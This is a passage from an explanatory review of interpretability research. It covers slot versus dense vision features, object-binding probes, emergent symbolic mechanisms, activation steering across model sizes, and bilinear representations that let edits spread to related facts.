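| 0.5 billion parameters | 44.3 | 46.7 | 1,340 | 1,226 |
| 3 billion | 56.7 | 54.3 | 1,596 | 1,443 |
| 7 billion | 63.8 | 60.8 | 1,758 | 1,505 |

Slots beat dense features on CV-Bench with the smallest language model, which Dey and colleagues overlook when they write that dense features win consistently. But the trend clearly favors dense features as the language model grows, and their lead on MME more than doubled.

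Slot models seem to have more trouble storing objects than separating them. Dey and colleagues kept the regions that a slot model had assigned to each object, but replaced each slot's contents with the plain average of the DINOv2 features in its region. This raised one model's accuracy at naming the object's category from 49.1% to 61.2%, but made almost no difference for another. When both models used plain averages, the one with better outlines gave better answers, so separating objects well also helps.

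Dense models have trouble with objects too. When Dey and colleagues blacked out everything in each image except the objects named in the question, Qwen-2.5-VL's score rose from 78.7 to 81.9 on POPE, a test of whether models can tell if an object is in a picture. Some of that gain may come from the detector that decided what to black out. For example, if the question is about a remote control and the detector finds none, the whole image is blacked out, which nearly gives away the answer. On CV-Bench, where this is less of a problem, the gain was about one point.

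Some researchers still add slots to pretrained features. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) does this for a world model but cautions that the slots aren't guaranteed to match physical objects.

### Do larger models bypass their structure?

Training favors any route that carries useful information, so a model is more likely to use a bypass if a lot of useful information lies outside its structured parts. Suppose a small network can detect 100 of the 112 attributes on a list of bird concepts, plus 10 useful features that aren't on the list. About 9% of the features it can use are unlisted. If a larger network detects all 112 attributes and 200 unlisted features, the share is 64%, and leakage or a bypass could reduce its training loss much more.

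But growth can also have the opposite effect. A larger network detects the listed concepts more reliably, so it has fewer mistakes to compensate for. If the list already covers nearly everything that matters, or the designer extends it as the model grows, the structured route may carry a larger share of the information.

The few measured trends are mildly encouraging. In Guide Labs' small models, the share of output passing through concepts rose with compute, though the 8B model's share was lower than predicted. Leakage from Shilov and colleagues' reserved weights also fell as models grew, up to 64 million parameters. In both cases, training enforced the structure throughout.

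Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions or earn rewards, and there is little direct evidence about what structure survives. Some should survive by construction. For example, the retrained Pong agent can't learn to use the opponent's position if it never receives that information, however long it trains. But a concept's meaning can change. If a developer fine-tunes a concept bottleneck on the label loss alone, λ is effectively zero, and the "black wings" value can drift toward whatever helps with the label. Steerling's named and discovered concepts began to overlap more even during its original training, which penalized overlap. A direct test would make the same set of overrides before and after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and compare how many mistakes they fix.

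### Objects and symbols that nobody built in

Large vision models seem to learn something about objects without slots. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tested whether a model's internal state shows which patches of an image belong together. The test applies a probe, or simple classifier, to the model's internal vectors. For patches with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, the probe estimates the probability that they belong to the same object as

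σ(xᵢᵀWxⱼ + b),

where training sets *W* and *b*, and σ turns any number into a probability. The signal was present in several pretrained models and was especially clear in DINOv2. Comparing the models also indicated that they acquire it during training rather than getting it from their architecture.

Dey and colleagues used this probe to compare DINOv2's features with three slot models. The probe was right about 79.6% of patch pairs for medium objects and 79.2% for small ones, ahead of all three slot models. On large objects, one slot model scored 75.4%, ahead of the probe's 71.1%. The probe was trained on labeled objects and the slot models weren't, so the comparison shows how much information the dense features contain, but not whether DINOv2 uses it to group patches.

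*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) explains the weakness on large objects. The probe becomes less likely to link two patches of the same object as the distance between them grows, until the probability levels off above zero. The signal also separates two objects of the same kind less reliably than objects of different kinds. So if someone wanted to correct a model's description of one sheep in a flock, the signal might not separate that sheep well from the one beside it.

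Language models may develop something like symbols. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B continues abstract patterns. Suppose the text is "cat dog cat, sun map sun, pen cup", and the next word should be "pen". They describe three steps, each carried out by different attention heads:

1. Early heads replace the words with variables, so that "pen" becomes A and "cup" becomes B.
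2. Middle heads continue the pattern A B A, which makes the next item A.
3. Late heads look up which word A stands for and output "pen".

In principle, a correction to the middle step would apply to every set of words, as a correction to a written rule would. Llama's designers didn't build this step in. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task and found that diverse training data mattered but built-in architectural biases did not. When trained on few words and rules, the networks first relied on simple word statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much more training.

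Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Others learned to draw the same pictures through ordinary training. The two kinds of network produced nearly identical pictures but represented them very differently. Changing one weight in the bred network for a skull could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. They call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*, because it splits one idea across unrelated parts and mixes it with others.

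Networks that draw one picture are very different from language models, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is in large models. It does show that a network can produce perfect output and still have an internal structure that would be very hard to correct. Yang and colleagues' circuit is evidence that training on varied data can produce better structure, at least for one kind of task.

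### Finding a concept and being able to change it

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe finds. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* did not establish that binding causes better performance on other tasks. In the medical triage test, a probe identified hazards far better than the model's own reports did, yet the corrections still failed to catch most of the hazards the model had missed.

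Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found a similar gap when they tried to steer dense models with single neurons. Forcing up the activation of the neuron that responded most selectively to a concept damaged the text without producing the concept. Steering worked when they pushed the internal state along a direction spread over many neurons. For example, a direction for "Paris" turned a neutral story toward the Eiffel Tower, and the text stayed fluent.

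Wu and colleagues also checked whether larger models are easier to steer, using 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. When they made the steering pushes comparable across models and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend in the Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, though the margin of error allows for a moderate increase. A common method had made steering seem steadily more effective with size, but it multiplies each model's concept vector by the same number, which produced pushes ranging from 12% to 27% of the size of the internal state in different models. Steering also worked in the larger models, so size alone doesn't seem to prevent steering from working in dense models.

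Models may also learn to express a concept before they can be steered toward it. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested saved versions of one model from different points in its training. The model could write angrily on request before steering toward anger had any noticeable effect. Steering began to work for anger about 68% of the way through training, and later for sadness and disgust. Some of this delay may come from using the same steering strength for every version, since Wu and colleagues' results show that a fixed strength can create false trends.

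### Edits that reach related facts

The best evidence that self-formed structure can make a dense model easier to correct comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*. They studied why a model that learns "Emily's husband is Julian" often can't say who Julian's wife is. In their account, this depends on whether the model has a *bilinear* structure, in which each relation is a matrix that connects two people's vectors. For a subject *s*, an object *o* and the relation "husband", the score is

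sᵀMo,

which should be 1 if *o* is the husband of *s* and 0 otherwise. The score for "wife" uses the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, written Mᵀ, because

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs.

Suppose each person's vector has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and

M = [0 1; 0 0].

The husband score is then the subject's *a* times the object's *b*, and the wife score is the subject's *b* times the object's *a*. Emily is (1, 0) and Julian is (0, 1), so "Emily's husband is Julian" and "Julian's wife is Emily" both score 1. Suppose Emily now marries Adam, whose vector is (0, 0), and an editor changes Adam's vector to (0, 1) and Julian's to (0, 0). "Emily's husband is Adam" now scores 1, and so does "Adam's wife is Emily", without a separate edit. The scores for both facts about Julian drop to 0. A model that stored the two directions separately would need a separate edit for each.

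Multiplying relation matrices gives the matrices for other relations. For example, a father is the mother's husband, so multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should give the one for "father".

Kim and colleagues trained 27 language models of 206 million parameters on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out who the fathers and mothers were, although the other facts implied this. Every model learned its training facts perfectly. Whether it could infer the missing parents depended on weight decay, a setting that discourages memorizing each fact separately by pulling weights toward zero during training. All the models with a weight decay below 1 did badly. Above that, some inferred nearly all the missing facts and others still failed, depending on their random starting point. Developers of language models commonly use about 0.1, so ordinary settings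 would not have produced the structure here.

In a model that succeeded, a bilinear probe on the middle layers identified relations between people in new families with over 95% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing within the family. Swapping the rows and columns of a relation's matrix gave the reverse relation, and multiplying relations' matrices gave the combined relation. None of this worked well in a model that failed.

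The researchers then changed one husband at a time by fine-tuning a single layer on the new fact. Nearly all the edits succeeded, both in models with bilinear structure and in models without it. The change usually carried over to the wife, the children and their father in models with the structure, but almost never in models without it. Unrelated facts were also more likely to stay the same in models with the structure. Across models, the strength of the structure accounted for 94% of the variation in how well edits spread. By comparison, AlphaEdit got 21% of logical consequences right in an ordinary pretrained model.

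This is a correlation, and whatever made some models form the structure could also have independently made edits spread. The families were also much tidier than real text, with only eight relations and no exceptions. Kim and colleagues say it's an open question whether large pretrained models contain similar structure, and they expect different kinds of knowledge to take different forms.

The probe found the clearest bilinear structure in layers 6 to 9, but edits to layers 1 to 4 spread best, so the probe's results didn't show the best place to edit. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to come while the model is still forming its representation of a person, before later layers use it.
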